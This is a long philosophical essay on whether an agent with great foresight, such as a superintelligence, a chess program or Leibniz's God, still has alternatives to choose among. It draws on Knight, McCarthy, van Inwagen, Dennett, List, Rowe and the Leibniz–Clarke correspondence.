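# Can a superintelligence that foresees the future still choose among futures?

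## What it would mean to be forced onto a single path

Foresight is the ability to work out what will happen, or what would happen if one acted in a certain way. It usually seems to help with choosing, since a driver who knows which road floods can take the other one. An agent is anything that selects actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, a chess program or a god. Philosophers, theologians and economists have long asked whether an agent could foresee so much that it had no choice left to make. The question arises most clearly for a superintelligence, a hypothetical mind far better than humans at reasoning and prediction. Such a mind might always see the best course at once and take it, or it might foresee what it was going to do before it had begun to deliberate.

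### Two arguments from foresight

These are different worries, and they need separate statements. Here is the first:

1. The agent foresees the result of every action it could take.
2. One of those results is better than all the others by the agent's own goals.
3. The agent always takes the action with the best result.
4. So only one future was ever open to it.

A poster on Physics Forums made nearly this argument in *Same subject, different angle (free will)* (2007), asking whether a man wise enough to predict the major consequences of his actions is free at all. Another poster replied that the wise option influences a decision without compelling it. The first poster asked whether our freedom is then just "a freedom to do stupid things", and the second accepted that description.

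Economists linked perfect knowledge to the loss of choice much earlier. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight imagined an economy in which everyone had perfect knowledge of the situation. Its managers would do routine work like any other labourer, because deciding what to do becomes a serious task only when people are ignorant of something. Knight thought it likely that, in a world where perfect knowledge was possible, we would find "all organisms automata". In 1964, James Buchanan made a related complaint about the economics of his day, which assumed that people have fixed preferences and know them fully. If I know what I want, he wrote, "a computer can make all of my choices for me". Fraser Institute's *What Should Economists Do—and Not Do?* (2023) gives the example of someone who knows for certain that a peach will please them more than a pear, so that taking the peach is a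 mechanical act. Conversely, according to *The Kaleidic Economics of G.L.S. Shackle*, the British economist held that if human choice is real, even complete knowledge of the present would not allow anyone to predict what follows a decision.

Knight and Buchanan's point is partly about the word "choice", which they reserve for cases where the agent has something to find out. We can accept their usage without accepting the conclusion of the numbered argument, because the pear was still available to the agent.

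The second argument concerns the agent's knowledge of itself:

1. The agent can predict events in the world, and its own actions are events in the world.
2. So it knows which action it will take before it deliberates.
3. To deliberate is to settle which action to take, and an agent that knows the answer has nothing to settle.
4. So it has nothing left to decide.

This version would apply just as well to an agent that foresaw its own blunders, because it does not depend on the agent being good at getting what it wants.

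The two arguments rely on different kinds of foresight. Conditional prediction is knowing what would follow from each action if the agent took it. Self-prediction is knowing, or assigning a probability to, which action the agent will take. Either can occur without the other. A chess player may know exactly what each of two moves leads to and still be undecided between them. Someone may also be quite sure he will accept a job but have no idea what will come of it. In a mixed case, an agent knows what will result from its choice but not necessarily what the alternatives would have brought. Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* examines decisions that people make with foreknowledge of their consequences. Many philosophers think such decisions raise a special problem for causal decision theory (roughly, the theory that one should rank actions by what they would cause).

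The popular image of being forced onto a single path comes from Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which Paul Atreides and his son Leto II see the future and feel trapped by it. Peden argues in *Prisoners of Prophecy* that they mostly have conditional prediction, an extreme awareness of what each choice would probably lead to, rather than a view of one fixed future. They are trapped because every path they can see contains horrors, and the only paths that avoid human extinction run through millennia of tyranny.

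### Options and best options

A little notation shows where the first argument goes wrong, or at least where it needs help. Let *s* be the state of the world when the agent acts. Let *A* be its option set, meaning all the actions it is able to take in that situation. For each action *a* in *A*, let *f(s,a)* be the outcome that would follow, and let *U* be a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how well it serves the agent's goals. The choice set *C* then contains the actions that do best:

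*C* = { *a* in *A* : *U(f(s,a))* ≥ *U(f(s,b))* for every *b* in *A* }

Suppose an agent has to protect a riverside town and has three plans. Raising the levee is worth 10, moving the houses 9, and buying pumps 4. All three plans are in the option set, but only raising the levee is in the choice set.

Suppose the agent starts with a poor model of the river and values the levee at only 7, so it concludes that the best plan is to move the houses. It then improves its model, finds that the levee is worth 10, and changes its mind. Better knowledge of *f* has changed the choice set that the agent computes, and therefore what it does, but it hasn't changed *A*. The town has the same crews, trucks and empty land as before, and the crews could still move the houses if the agent ordered them to.

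The worry is partly right, because better knowledge can also leave an agent with fewer actions worth taking. An agent with a crude model might rate the levee and the new houses equally, while one with a finer model might find a single best plan. Even a perfect model might not always leave exactly one, since some options may be tied or impossible to compare on a common scale.

Knowledge can change the option set in one sense, by adding options. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen gives a suitable example in *The Powers of Rational Beings* (van Inwagen 2009), his textbook chapter on free will. Someone asks you to do something about a document locked in a safe, and you say that you can't because you don't know the combination. If you had known it, you would have been able to. Learning the combination removes no options on either reading of *A*. If *A* lists bodily movements, it stays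 the same, because your fingers could have turned the dial to the right numbers all along. If *A* lists things you can reliably bring about, it grows.

So even if one action is best and the agent always takes the best action, it doesn't follow that only one future was ever open. That would follow only if the agent were also unable to take any other action. This may be true of some agents. A program might be unable to produce any move except the one it ranks highest, and theologians have argued over whether a perfectly good being could do less than the best. But whether an agent is able to act otherwise depends on how it works, and the fact that it foresees the future doesn't show that it can't.

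Foresight doesn't supply *U* either. The notation treats the agent's goals as given, but Buchanan denied that human goals are given. He observed that people often want to become somewhat different people, by finishing college or becoming better spouses, and that the choices they make now change their later preferences in ways they can't fully foresee. If he is right, an agent could know everything about rivers and levees and still have to decide what to care about. This reply works only for agents whose goals are unsettled in this way, not for one with a fixed utility function.

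### Four things "a single path" can mean

Much of the pull of both arguments comes from sliding between four claims:

1. Only one future happens.
2. Only one action is available.
3. Only one action is best.
4. The agent already knows which action it will take.

The weakest claim is that only one future happens. Van Inwagen pictures time as a road that may fork, and even at a fork the traveller takes only one branch. If the traveller went left, that doesn't show the right branch was closed. Inferring that it was requires accepting fatalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* defines as the view that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do.

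Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. This is a stronger claim than that only one future will happen. Van Inwagen illustrates it by imagining that God returns the universe to its state at noon on 11 March 1893 and then leaves it alone. If determinism is true, the same two world wars would follow in every detail, even if God did this a thousand times.

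In a deterministic world, if you switch on a light at seven in the morning because you chose to, your choice is one of the steps by which the state of the world at six leads to the lit bulb. Determinism doesn't mean that something settles the future without waiting for the agent. *Timeless Control* caricatures that misreading as a "Determinator" that writes down at six what you will choose at seven and, separately, whether the bulb will be on two minutes later.

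Philosophers have long disputed whether determinism would nonetheless leave only one action *available*. Compatibilists hold that an agent can choose freely even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. The disagreement affects what belongs in *A*, which contains what the agent is "able" to do. Many compatibilists would include moving the houses because the agent would succeed if it chose to do so. An incompatibilist will answer that the plan doesn't belong in *A* if the past and the laws of nature already rule out that choice. The chess program is the case to use for weighing these answers.

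An agent can be down to one available action without knowing it. Van Inwagen's John sits in a room, deliberating about whether to leave, unaware that the door is locked. Only staying is available, and John doesn't yet know that he will stay. (Staying is also his best available action, but only in the empty sense in which the sole runner in a race comes first. So the claim that one action is available does bring with it the claim that one is best. It doesn't bring knowledge.)

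In the levee example, a plan can be the best without being the only one available or the one the agent knows it will pick. Three plans are available, at least on the compatibilist's reading, and one of them is best. Until the agent has compared them, it doesn't know which it will pick. It may not pick the best one, because it could miscalculate, or see what is best and do something else, as many people do.

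Peden gives an everyday example of an agent predicting its own action. He can predict that he will not become an early riser tomorrow, although he might want to. His prediction may well be correct even if rising early would be better and nothing prevents him from doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) explains why such knowledge does not threaten free choice. If I believe on strong evidence that classes begin on a certain date, and they do, then I knew it in advance, but events could still have proved me wrong. Ordinary foreknowledge requires only a well-grounded belief that turns out to be true. A being whose beliefs about the future *cannot* be false is a much harder case, since nobody can now change what it believed yesterday.

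So none of the four claims entails all the others. A superintelligence may have "only one path" in one of these senses but not in the rest.

### How good a predictor?

Both arguments are strongest when the agent's foresight is perfect. The standard picture of a perfect predictor comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In an 1814 passage quoted at length in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything at one instant, and could analyse all of this. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past.

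Strictly speaking, Laplace described a being that calculates the one future that will occur. If the being is part of the world, that future includes its own actions, so it is a self-predictor. To find out what would have happened under the plan worth 9, which nobody carries out, it must also change the description of the world so that someone does carry it out, and then calculate again.

A merely "highly predictive" agent falls short of complete foresight in at least two ways. Heninger and Johnson define superintelligence as generously as they can, as a mind with as much computing power and memory as you like but subject to the laws of physics. Even that mind can't measure anything with perfect precision, and in some systems tiny errors grow exponentially until they make the forecast useless. The second limit is computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* reports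 mathematical results showing that no intelligence embedded in a world remotely like ours, not even an infinite one, could have the computing power to predict that world's future. Determinism might therefore be true although nobody inside the world could use it to foresee everything.

A real predictor has only credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Instead of *U(f(s,a))*, it uses the expected utility of each action, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given that action. Suppose the levee has an 80 per cent chance of holding, and is worth 10 if it holds and nothing if it fails. Its expected utility is 8, so moving the houses, which is certain to yield 9, is now the best plan.

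I don't think uncertainty brings choice back by itself, and neither did the first poster on Physics Forums. Knight and Buchanan suggest that uncertainty does bring it back.

When another poster brought up a gambler with a one-in-three chance of winning at five to one, the first poster replied that the odds just give the gambler an equation to solve, and a wise gambler acts on the solution. An agent that maximises expected utility responds to probabilities as mechanically as Buchanan's fruit-eater responds to peaches. The first argument therefore doesn't need perfect foresight if "best result" is changed to "best expected result", but it still has the same gap between what is best and what is available.

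### Eight cases

Eight cases test different steps of the two arguments. A deterministic chess program, which must play the move it computes, tests whether determinism leaves an agent any alternatives. The God of the philosophers, as a perfect creator, tests whether an agent that must do the best has only one thing it can do. A being that already knows its future acts tests whether an agent can still deliberate about acts it knows it will perform. Programs that predict their own next action test whether an agent can hold a stable prediction of a decision that may depend on that prediction. A forecaster that must announce its forecast tests whether any forecast stays accurate once people have heard it. When a predictor faces an opponent who commits first, its foresight may narrow its good options and leave it worse off than a player with less foresight. A planner facing the weather shows how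 far ahead even an excellent predictor can see, and what it can still choose beyond that point. Finally, a single planner that steers the long-run future tests whether one agent's choice could remove the alternatives of everyone who comes later.

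## A chess program that must play the move it computes

The computer scientist John McCarthy (2000) describes how chess programs usually choose a move. Given a position, the program lists the available moves, scores each one, and plays the move with the highest score.

The scores come from looking ahead. Suppose the program is playing White and has three moves, and Black has two replies to each. The program estimates how good each resulting position is for White, in units of one pawn:

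| White's move | After Black's reply 1 | After Black's reply 2 | What White can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade queens | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Check with the rook | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Push the pawn | 0 | +4 | 0 |

The program assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each move is worth the lower of its two numbers. The rook check has the highest value, so the program plays it. Real programs look many moves further ahead and skip lines that can't affect the answer, but they choose moves the same way.

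If the program runs on a single processor, searches to a fixed depth and has no outside source of randomness, it will play the rook check every time it has the same position and the same contents of memory. Letting it break ties "at random" makes little difference. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett, who point out that a computer's random-number routines produce the same digits after every restart. A machine playing chess against itself from a cold start would therefore repeat the whole series of games. Is there any sense in which the program could have pushed the pawn?

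### Can, but won't

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a sense of "can" that a deterministic machine could use in its own reasoning. They pictured the world as a set of boxes connected by wires. Each box has a state and sends signals to other boxes, and the states and signals at one moment determine the states at the next. To find out what a box can do, you cut its outgoing wires and send whatever signals you like along them to the other boxes. The box can bring about a result if some sequence of those signals would bring it about.

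The worked example has three boxes, all starting at 0. At each step, box 2's number increases by the number box 1 sends plus twice the number box 3 sends. Box 1 sends 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, while box 3 always sends 0. So box 2 goes through 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, skipping 1.

Box 1 could have put box 2 in state 1. If we cut box 1's wire and sent box 2 a 1 in its place at the first step, box 2 would go to 1. Box 3 could not have done this, because whatever it sends, box 2 still receives a 2 from box 1 at the first step, and box 2's number never goes down. As McCarthy later put it, box 1 can put box 2 in state 1 but won't. This difference between boxes 1 and 3 is real, even though everything in the system is equally determined.

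The natural place to cut the chess program is between the part that selects a move and the part that sends it to the board. Any legal move could pass from the first part to the second, so the program can push the pawn. It can't move a bishop like a knight, because that move would be rejected as illegal.

McCarthy and Hayes observe that what a person can do depends on where one draws the boundary between him and everything else. If the boundary is at the joints, he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would do it. If it is at the nerves running to the muscles, he can't jump over the building but he can ride a unicycle. If it is at an imaginary "organ of will" that passes decisions to the rest of the brain, he can't dial the President's secret number, because he doesn't know it. One could narrow the notion further, until a person can do only what he actually does.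 McCarthy and Hayes thought that this last notion would be superfluous, but an incompatibilist thinks it's the one that matters.

Another oddity, which they acknowledge, is that on this account what a box can do depends on its place in the system and not on what is inside it. If a device that always plays the first move on the list replaced the chess program, it "could" do everything the program can. For some purposes this is the right result. McCarthy remarked that East Germany did not deny its citizens the kind of freedom people hope to find in quantum mechanics, but did deny them choices. Still, a device that always plays the first move isn't choosing anything.

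### Computing the options, then picking one

McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, supplied what was missing by looking inside the box. He splits the mechanism that produces an action into two parts. One part works out the possible actions and what each would lead to. The other decides which result the agent prefers, and does that action. For an agent with two actions, *a1* and *a2*, in situation *s*, the second part follows the rule

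*Choose(a1, a2, s)* = *a1* if the agent prefers *Result(a1, s)* to *Result(a2, s)*, and otherwise *a2*.

*Result* is a branching theory, which gives a consequence for each action without specifying which action will occur. Adding the rule for *Choose* makes the whole theory deterministic, but the machine still has to use the branching theory to work out what it will do. McCarthy thought the human feeling of freedom comes from this process, since people can observe themselves when they have identified the options but not yet picked one.

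Chess programs meet this standard. McCarthy thinks a frog catching a fly probably doesn't, because it reacts directly to what it sees. A tic-tac-toe program that looks up each position in a table and plays the move listed there doesn't either, even if it plays exactly like a program that compares moves. So whether a system meets McCarthy's standard depends on how it works, and can't be determined from its behaviour alone.

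McCarthy's other example of a system that fails the test is a program by Ken Thompson that played chess endings perfectly by consulting a table. So a program with perfect foresight of an ending might have no free will in McCarthy's sense, although a weaker program that had to search would have some. The result depends on what is in the table, though. If it lists a move for every position, the program only has to play the listed move. If it lists the *value* of every position, the program still uses McCarthy's two-part mechanism, with a very good first part, because it must go through its legal moves, look up the value of the position each one leads to, and pick the best.

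Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) explains "could" by what such a search must assume. A simple planner starts from the present state and collects every state it knows how to reach through some series of actions. If you know how to drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, you can add Berkeley to the collection. The planner labels its basic actions reachable from the outset, because otherwise it would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky suggests that the feeling of "I could do that" is what it is like to have a plan labeled reachable. In full, the thought is "I could reach X by taking action Y, if I wanted".

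On this reading, a man could jump off a cliff even though it is physically impossible that he will. It's enough that jumping is one of the actions his mind can evaluate, and that his mind is built so that it will never select it. The chess program could push the pawn in the same sense. (It is harder to say what "would happen" under an unchosen action when the program is part of the world it reasons about, a difficulty that *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* takes up.)

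Yudkowsky also claims that you can't write a decision algorithm that directly outputs the only action it can possibly output. McCarthy's lookup table seems to be a counterexample. Perhaps the table isn't a *decision* algorithm, since whoever made it had to compare the moves. But then the claim is partly a definition of "decision", and it implies that a decider must represent alternatives, not that those alternatives are open.

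### The consequence argument

That gap is where the incompatibilist comes in. She can accept everything so far about wires and searches and still say that the program had no alternative. Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument for this, the consequence argument, and developed it at length in 1983. Let *P* be a complete description of the world at some time before there were any computers or people. Let *L* be the laws of nature, and let *M* be the statement that the program plays the rook check. Say that an agent has "no choice about" a truth if nothing it was able to do would have made that truth false. The argument uses two rules:

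- **Alpha:** if something is necessarily true, nobody has a choice about it.
- **Beta:** if nobody has a choice about *p*, and nobody has a choice about the fact that *if p then q*, then nobody has a choice about *q*.

It then runs as follows:

1. If determinism is true, then necessarily, if *P* and *L* are both true, so is *M*.
2. It follows that, necessarily, if *P* is true, then if *L* is true, *M* is true.
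3. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about the whole conditional in step 2.
4. Nobody has a choice about *P*, since it concerns the remote past.
5. By Beta, nobody has a choice about the fact that if *L* is true, *M* is true.
6. Nobody has a choice about *L*, the laws of nature.
7. By Beta again, nobody has a choice about *M*.

Neither the program nor its programmers had a choice about the rook check. If our world is deterministic, the same reasoning applies to every human action. Steps 1 and 2 only spell out determinism, so a compatibilist has to object to the rules, step 4, step 6, or the meaning given to "no choice".

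The oldest answer, which many compatibilists would also give about the levee, is that the program could have pushed the pawn because it *would* have done so if its selecting part had selected that move. McCarthy and Hayes's account of "can" is a precise version of this answer. But someone might be unable to make the choice. A man with a severe phobia of dogs would stroke the dog if he chose to, but he may be unable to choose to. Incompatibilists think the program is always in this man's position.

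David Lewis instead challenged steps 4 and 6. If the program had pushed the pawn, either the past or the laws would have been slightly different. That doesn't mean the program could have changed the past or broken a law. Lewis accepted that we are able to do things such that, if we did them, some actual law would have failed a little beforehand. He denied that we are able to cause such a failure, as we would by throwing something faster than light. In the first, weaker sense of "able", an agent has a choice about the laws, and step 6 is false. Incompatibilists doubt that this weaker sense gives us enough freedom.

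Thomas McKay and David Johnson challenged Beta by showing that Alpha and Beta together imply that if you have no choice about each of two facts, you have no choice about their both being true. Suppose you could have tossed a coin but didn't. You had no choice about its not landing heads, because you couldn't have made it land heads, and the same is true of tails. But you did have a choice about its landing *neither* way, since you could have tossed it. Van Inwagen conceded the point and repaired the argument with a stricter notion of "no choice", so the worry survives the counterexample.

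### Which possibilities count?

Dennett answers that the incompatibilist considers the wrong set of possibilities. In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, Taylor and Dennett (2010) discuss the philosopher John Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it with conditions "as they precisely were". Taylor and Dennett think Austin misunderstood what such claims mean. To find out whether a golfer could have holed a putt, we look at situations very similar to the actual one and see whether he holes it in some of them. If we allow only *identical* situations, the answer is trivially no under determinism. But even a hopeless player could have holed it if we allow situations in which he has had years of lessons.

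The same test works on the chess program. If it sometimes pushes the pawn when it has a little less time or slightly different data in its memory, then it could have pushed the pawn. By contrast, a program with a bug that stops it from ever promoting a pawn to a knight won't do so in any nearby situation, however good the move would be. A programmer needs to know about that difference, and can't learn it from the fact that both programs are deterministic.

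Helen Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, follows Dennett in calling the strict method of selecting possible situations "narrow" and the relaxed one "broad", but she doubts that the broad method establishes as much as he wants. Dennett had argued that determinism doesn't make everything inevitable, because even in a deterministic world some things avoid harms. For example, a chess program avoids checkmate when it detects the threat and moves its king out of the way. Steward replies that no incompatibilist said that things that *don't* happen are inevitable. The question is whether what does happen, here the king move, is inevitable. If Dennett says that the program could, in the broad sense, have left its king where it was, incompatibilists can agree and point out that they were asking about the narrow sense.

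Neither side has an argument that should make the other change its view. Both agree that only one move is possible once you hold every detail of the machine fixed, but they disagree about whether this is the sense of "possible" that matters for choice.

None of the consequence argument's seven steps, however, depends on the program predicting anything or on the rook check being a good move. The argument applies equally to a program that looks two moves ahead, one that looks forty moves ahead, and one that always plays the worst move on the board. All three had only one available action if the argument is sound, and they have equally many available moves if it fails, so in either case better prediction removes no options, as with the levee.

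### List's test

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2024) argues that a system has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and goals, it has alternative possibilities to choose from, and those beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. He tries to settle such cases by asking whether we can explain the system better if we treat it as this kind of agent.

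List is a compatibilist, like almost 60 per cent of the professional philosophers in a survey he cites, but he still thinks free will requires real alternatives. He says that what is possible depends on the level of description. At the level of a computer's logic gates, one state fixes the next. A description in terms of goals and beliefs is coarser, because many different gate states fit it. Some of those states may lead to one action and some to another, so more than one future is possible at the coarser level.

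An incompatibilist will object that this openness comes from leaving out details. Describing a clock only as "showing some time in the morning" leaves several next positions of its hands possible, but it doesn't make the clock free. List has to reply that the agent-level description of a person does more than leave out details. We can't explain why people vote or keep promises without it, and it assumes that they had options.

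List himself thinks that a chess computer fails the test. We can describe it as considering every legal move and choosing the best, but List argues that we can explain its behaviour equally well, without mentioning choice, by a rule that takes each position to the next. He says the same of a thermostat, which we could describe as "believing" that the room is too cold.

This seems too quick. We can write down a thermostat's rule and use it, but while we can say that a strong chess program has such a rule too, the only practical way to state it may be "play the move that comes out best according to the search". List admits in a footnote that if we need the program's objective to define the rule, we may not have eliminated the choice. He also allows that an AI system could qualify if it were so complex that we could not, in practice, explain its behavior without referring to goals. By that standard,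 a modern chess program is a stronger candidate than his example suggests, at least when we want to explain a move such as a rook sacrifice.

The standard also raises the question of whose explanations count. McCarthy imagined superhuman Martians who predict a chess program by following the electronics. They would have no practical need to mention its goals. If the need to mention goals is what makes something an agent, the program's freedom would depend on who was explaining it. List prefers to treat that need only as evidence of agency, in which case the Martians might overlook an agent.

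### What perfect foresight leaves open

Games let us consider foresight separately from the dispute over determinism, because perfect foresight already exists in some of them. Solving a game means working out the result if both sides play perfectly. Anyone who has played enough tic-tac-toe knows it is a draw. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta announced that checkers is also a draw, after a computation that had run on and off since 1989. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa reported the same result for Othello on its standard board.

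Several moves can lead to the same result, so knowing the result doesn't always tell you which move to play. In tic-tac-toe, all nine opening moves lead to a draw with perfect play, so a player who only wants to avoid losing has nine equally good options. If the first player opens in the centre, the second can hold the draw by taking any corner, but if the first player opens in a corner, the second must take the centre.

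Nobody has solved chess from the starting position, but endgame tables solve it for positions with few pieces. Programmers build the tables backwards. They start with all the checkmates, then find every position from which a player can checkmate in one move, and so on until they find no more wins, at which point the remaining positions are draws. McCarthy wrote in 2005 that looking up moves directly was infeasible beyond five pieces, but there are now complete tables for seven, counting the kings.

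Black has only a king, on h8. White has a king on g6 and a rook on a7, and it is White's turn. White has 20 legal moves, 14 with the rook and 6 with the king. Moving the rook to g7 is a blunder because Black then has no legal move but is not in check, so the game is a draw by stalemate. The other 19 moves all keep the win, since a king and rook can always beat a lone king if Black can't capture the rook or escape by stalemate. Only moving the rook to a8 gives checkmate immediately.

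If we swap the rook for a queen, the numbers change:

| White's piece on a7 | Legal moves | Moves that keep the win | Moves that mate at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Queen | 27 | 25 | 4 |

With the queen, moves to a2 and f7 give stalemate, while moves to a8, b8, g7 and h7 all give checkmate.

The legal moves are the option set, and the other two columns are the choice sets for two different goals. In the rook position, a perfect player who cares only about winning has 19 best moves, while a perfect player who wants to win as fast as possible has only one. Both players foresee the same things, so the difference comes from the second player's more demanding goal. In the queen position, even that goal leaves four best moves.

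Perfect knowledge of who is winning isn't even enough to win. A program that knew only that 19 moves kept the win, and picked among them without any further rule, might shuffle its rook back and forth until the game was drawn under the fifty-move rule. It needs some way of making progress, such as preferring shorter wins, and then some way of breaking the remaining ties. (Whether a perfect agent needs a reason to pick one of several equally good options is a question that theologians have asked about God.)

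### Predicting the winner but not the moves

An observer can also know who will win a game without knowing which moves will be played. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* (from If Anyone Builds It) gives the example of the chess program Stockfish 17. If you play against it, you can be almost certain that it will win, but you can't predict its moves, because that would require playing chess at least as well as it does.

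You can be confident that Stockfish will beat you without being able to predict its moves, even though the moves produce the result. You know that it selects moves for their tendency to win, and that it's much better at this than you are. Whatever you play, it will probably find a good reply. It could do so in a great many different games, and you give each one only a small probability, but Stockfish wins nearly all of them.

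How well an observer can predict the program's move depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power. McCarthy's Martians can predict it from the electronics. Someone less gifted, even with no skill at chess, can copy the program onto another computer, enter the position and see what it plays. An ordinary player may only be able to rule out the obviously disastrous moves, leaving two that the program might choose. The program is deterministic whoever is observing it. So we can't judge whether its move is free by whether we can predict it, just as foreknowing what a person will do doesn't show that the person isn't free.

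If Anyone Builds It generalises from Stockfish that as an AI gets smarter, its exact actions become harder to predict, while its success in getting what it is after becomes easier to predict. The claim about success is plausible as long as we know what the AI is after and nothing equally capable is working against it. The claim about actions depends on how many good routes the AI has to its goal. In the rook position, a beginner might play any of 20 moves, but anyone with the table can name the move a perfect player would make to win fastest.

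## A perfect being that must create the best world

In the rook ending, a perfect player who wanted to win as fast as possible had only one best move. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought God was in a similar position when choosing which possible world to create. A possible world is one way everything could have gone, from beginning to end. God knows all of them and how good each one is. Since he is perfectly good, he wants the best, and since he is all-powerful, nothing prevents him from creating it. Leibniz inferred that the actual world, including its wars and earthquakes, is the best of all possible worlds.

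Two centuries before Knight wrote about automata, Leibniz's critics complained that a God who must create the best world has nothing to choose. Samuel Clarke, an English theologian and ally of Isaac Newton, made this complaint in letters he exchanged with Leibniz from 1715 until Leibniz died the next year.

### Two kinds of necessity

In *Mr. Leibnitz's Fifth Paper*, Leibniz answered Clarke by distinguishing two kinds of necessity. Something is metaphysically necessary if its opposite implies a contradiction, as with the truths of arithmetic. It is morally necessary if a wise being chooses it because it is best. Leibniz held that God's creation of the best world is necessary only in the moral sense, and that the inferior worlds are still possible because none of them contains a contradiction. He called it "blending Power and Will" to infer that a world is impossible because God would never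 choose it.

That closely matches the distinction between an option set and a choice set. God's power determines which worlds he could create, and his will picks the best of them. Leibniz also denied that moral necessity reduces freedom. He called acting in the best way without hindrance "the most perfect Liberty", and thought that other minds imitate this liberty when they pursue what seems best to them.

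The American philosopher William Rowe argued that the distinction doesn't hold up in God's case. He set out the argument in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom*, and it comes to this:

1. Necessarily, if God exists and is all-powerful, perfectly wise and perfectly good, he chooses to create the best possible world.
2. Necessarily, God exists and is all-powerful, perfectly wise and perfectly good.
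3. So, necessarily, God chooses to create the best possible world.

Leibniz accepted both premises. He held that anyone who does less good than he could lacks wisdom or goodness, which gives the first premise, and that God's existence and perfections are necessary truths, which gives the second. The conclusion follows because, by a standard rule of logic, whatever follows necessarily from a necessary truth is itself necessary. The young Leibniz considered rejecting that rule. If Rowe is right, God could not have created a different world, just as he could not have made two and two equal five.

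Leibniz can still insist that an inferior world contains no contradiction in itself. The contradiction appears only when we add that a perfect being chose it. McCarthy and Hayes similarly set aside whatever would in fact determine a box's output when they cut its outgoing wires to find out what it could do. Rowe replies, much as an incompatibilist would, that once we put the perfect being back, the inferior worlds are no longer possible in any sense that would help God.

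Other worlds may not be possible in any sense. If God exists in every possible world and can create only the best one, then there is just one possible world, and it is the best only because there are no others. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* calls this result "modal collapse".

The necessity in this argument comes from God's goodness rather than God's knowledge. A necessarily good being with only a rough idea of how the possible worlds would turn out would still have to create whichever world *looked* best, just as Leibniz's God must. Perfect knowledge ensures that the being creates the right world. A good person who does something worse than she could have done becomes a little less good, but God can't lose any goodness.

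Rowe's argument doesn't require God to exist necessarily. Senor points out in *Defending Divine Freedom* that it is enough for God to be good, wise and powerful in a "stable" way, meaning that he always has these qualities and can do nothing to change that. Senor compares this to a man with stable blindness, who can't see even though he has normal sight in some possible worlds. So a version of Rowe's argument applies to any agent that always acts on unalterable goals, however far ahead it can see.

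### Clarke's reply

Clarke agreed that God always does what is best but denied that anything makes him do it. Leibniz had compared a mind's motives to the weights on a balance. Clarke objected in *Dr. Clarke's Fifth Reply* that a balance is entirely passive, whereas a mind passively receives an impression from a motive but then acts by its own power. He therefore considered moral necessity only a figure of speech. A good being can't do evil while it remains good, but Clarke thought this had no bearing on whether the being is the source of its own actions.

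Elsewhere he gave the example of God promising not to destroy the world on a certain day. God certainly won't destroy it that day, but it would be absurd to say that he has lost the power to do so.

Clarke's God therefore resembles the chess program, which could have pushed the pawn if its selecting part had selected that move. But Clarke located freedom in the power to *choose* otherwise, and even said that a prisoner in chains is free to choose to leave. Rowe replies that God can't choose to break his promise, since a perfectly good being who made that choice would no longer be perfectly good. Clarke himself wrote that God "cannot but do always what is best and wisest", so by Clarke's own definition of freedom, God doesn't do the best freely.

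Clarke answered that God's inability to do wrong doesn't reduce his liberty, just as his inability to do something self-contradictory doesn't reduce his power. Rowe thinks this may show that God is still omnipotent, because a being can be all-powerful without being able to make a square circle. But if freedom requires an alternative, God still isn't free, because he has no alternative, whatever the reason.

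### Does anyone owe this God thanks?

*Can God be Free?* (Rowe 2002) also concludes that if God had to create the best world, we have no basis for thanking or praising him for it.

Senor disagrees. He imagines an aunt who often sends you generous gifts. Given her upbringing, her religious convictions and your relative need, she can't really resist sending them. Senor thinks you should still thank her. He thinks you should even thank a self-serving uncle who gave you something mainly for the tax deduction, provided the uncle could see that it would benefit you. He also thinks worshippers praise God for what he *is*, which doesn't depend on whether he could have acted differently.

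These examples persuasively suggest that we owe thanks to people who knowingly benefit us, whether or not they could have held back. But they don't show that the aunt had a choice, so Rowe could give up his claim about thanks and keep his claim about freedom.

### Adams denies that God must create the best

Robert Adams argued against the first premise of Rowe's argument in a 1972 essay, *Must God Create the Best?* Suppose that God could have created a world worth 10 but created one worth 9. All the creatures in it have lives worth living, and each is at least as happy as it would have been in any other world. None of them would have existed in the world worth 10. Adams argues that God has wronged no one, because the creatures he made could not have been better off, and the inhabitants of the better world are merely possible beings, who have no rights.

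Adams also denied that creating the lesser world would show a defect of character. A man who breeds goldfish does nothing wrong or irrational, although he could have bred cats or dogs, which are more excellent animals. And God might create less excellent creatures out of grace, which Adams understands as a readiness to love people regardless of their merit.

Rowe replies first that avoiding wrongdoing isn't enough for perfection. If one creator makes a world worth 9 and another makes a world worth 10, the second may be morally better even if the first has broken no obligation. His second reply is that a gracious God could love any creatures he made and still prefer to make the best, just as parents may be ready to love any child they have and still prefer to have a healthy one. And if God loves all possible creatures regardless of merit, his love gives him no reason to create some rather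 than others.

Senor adds that if grace is valuable, each world's total value already includes it. A world with plenty of room for grace may be the one worth 10, in which case God would create it.

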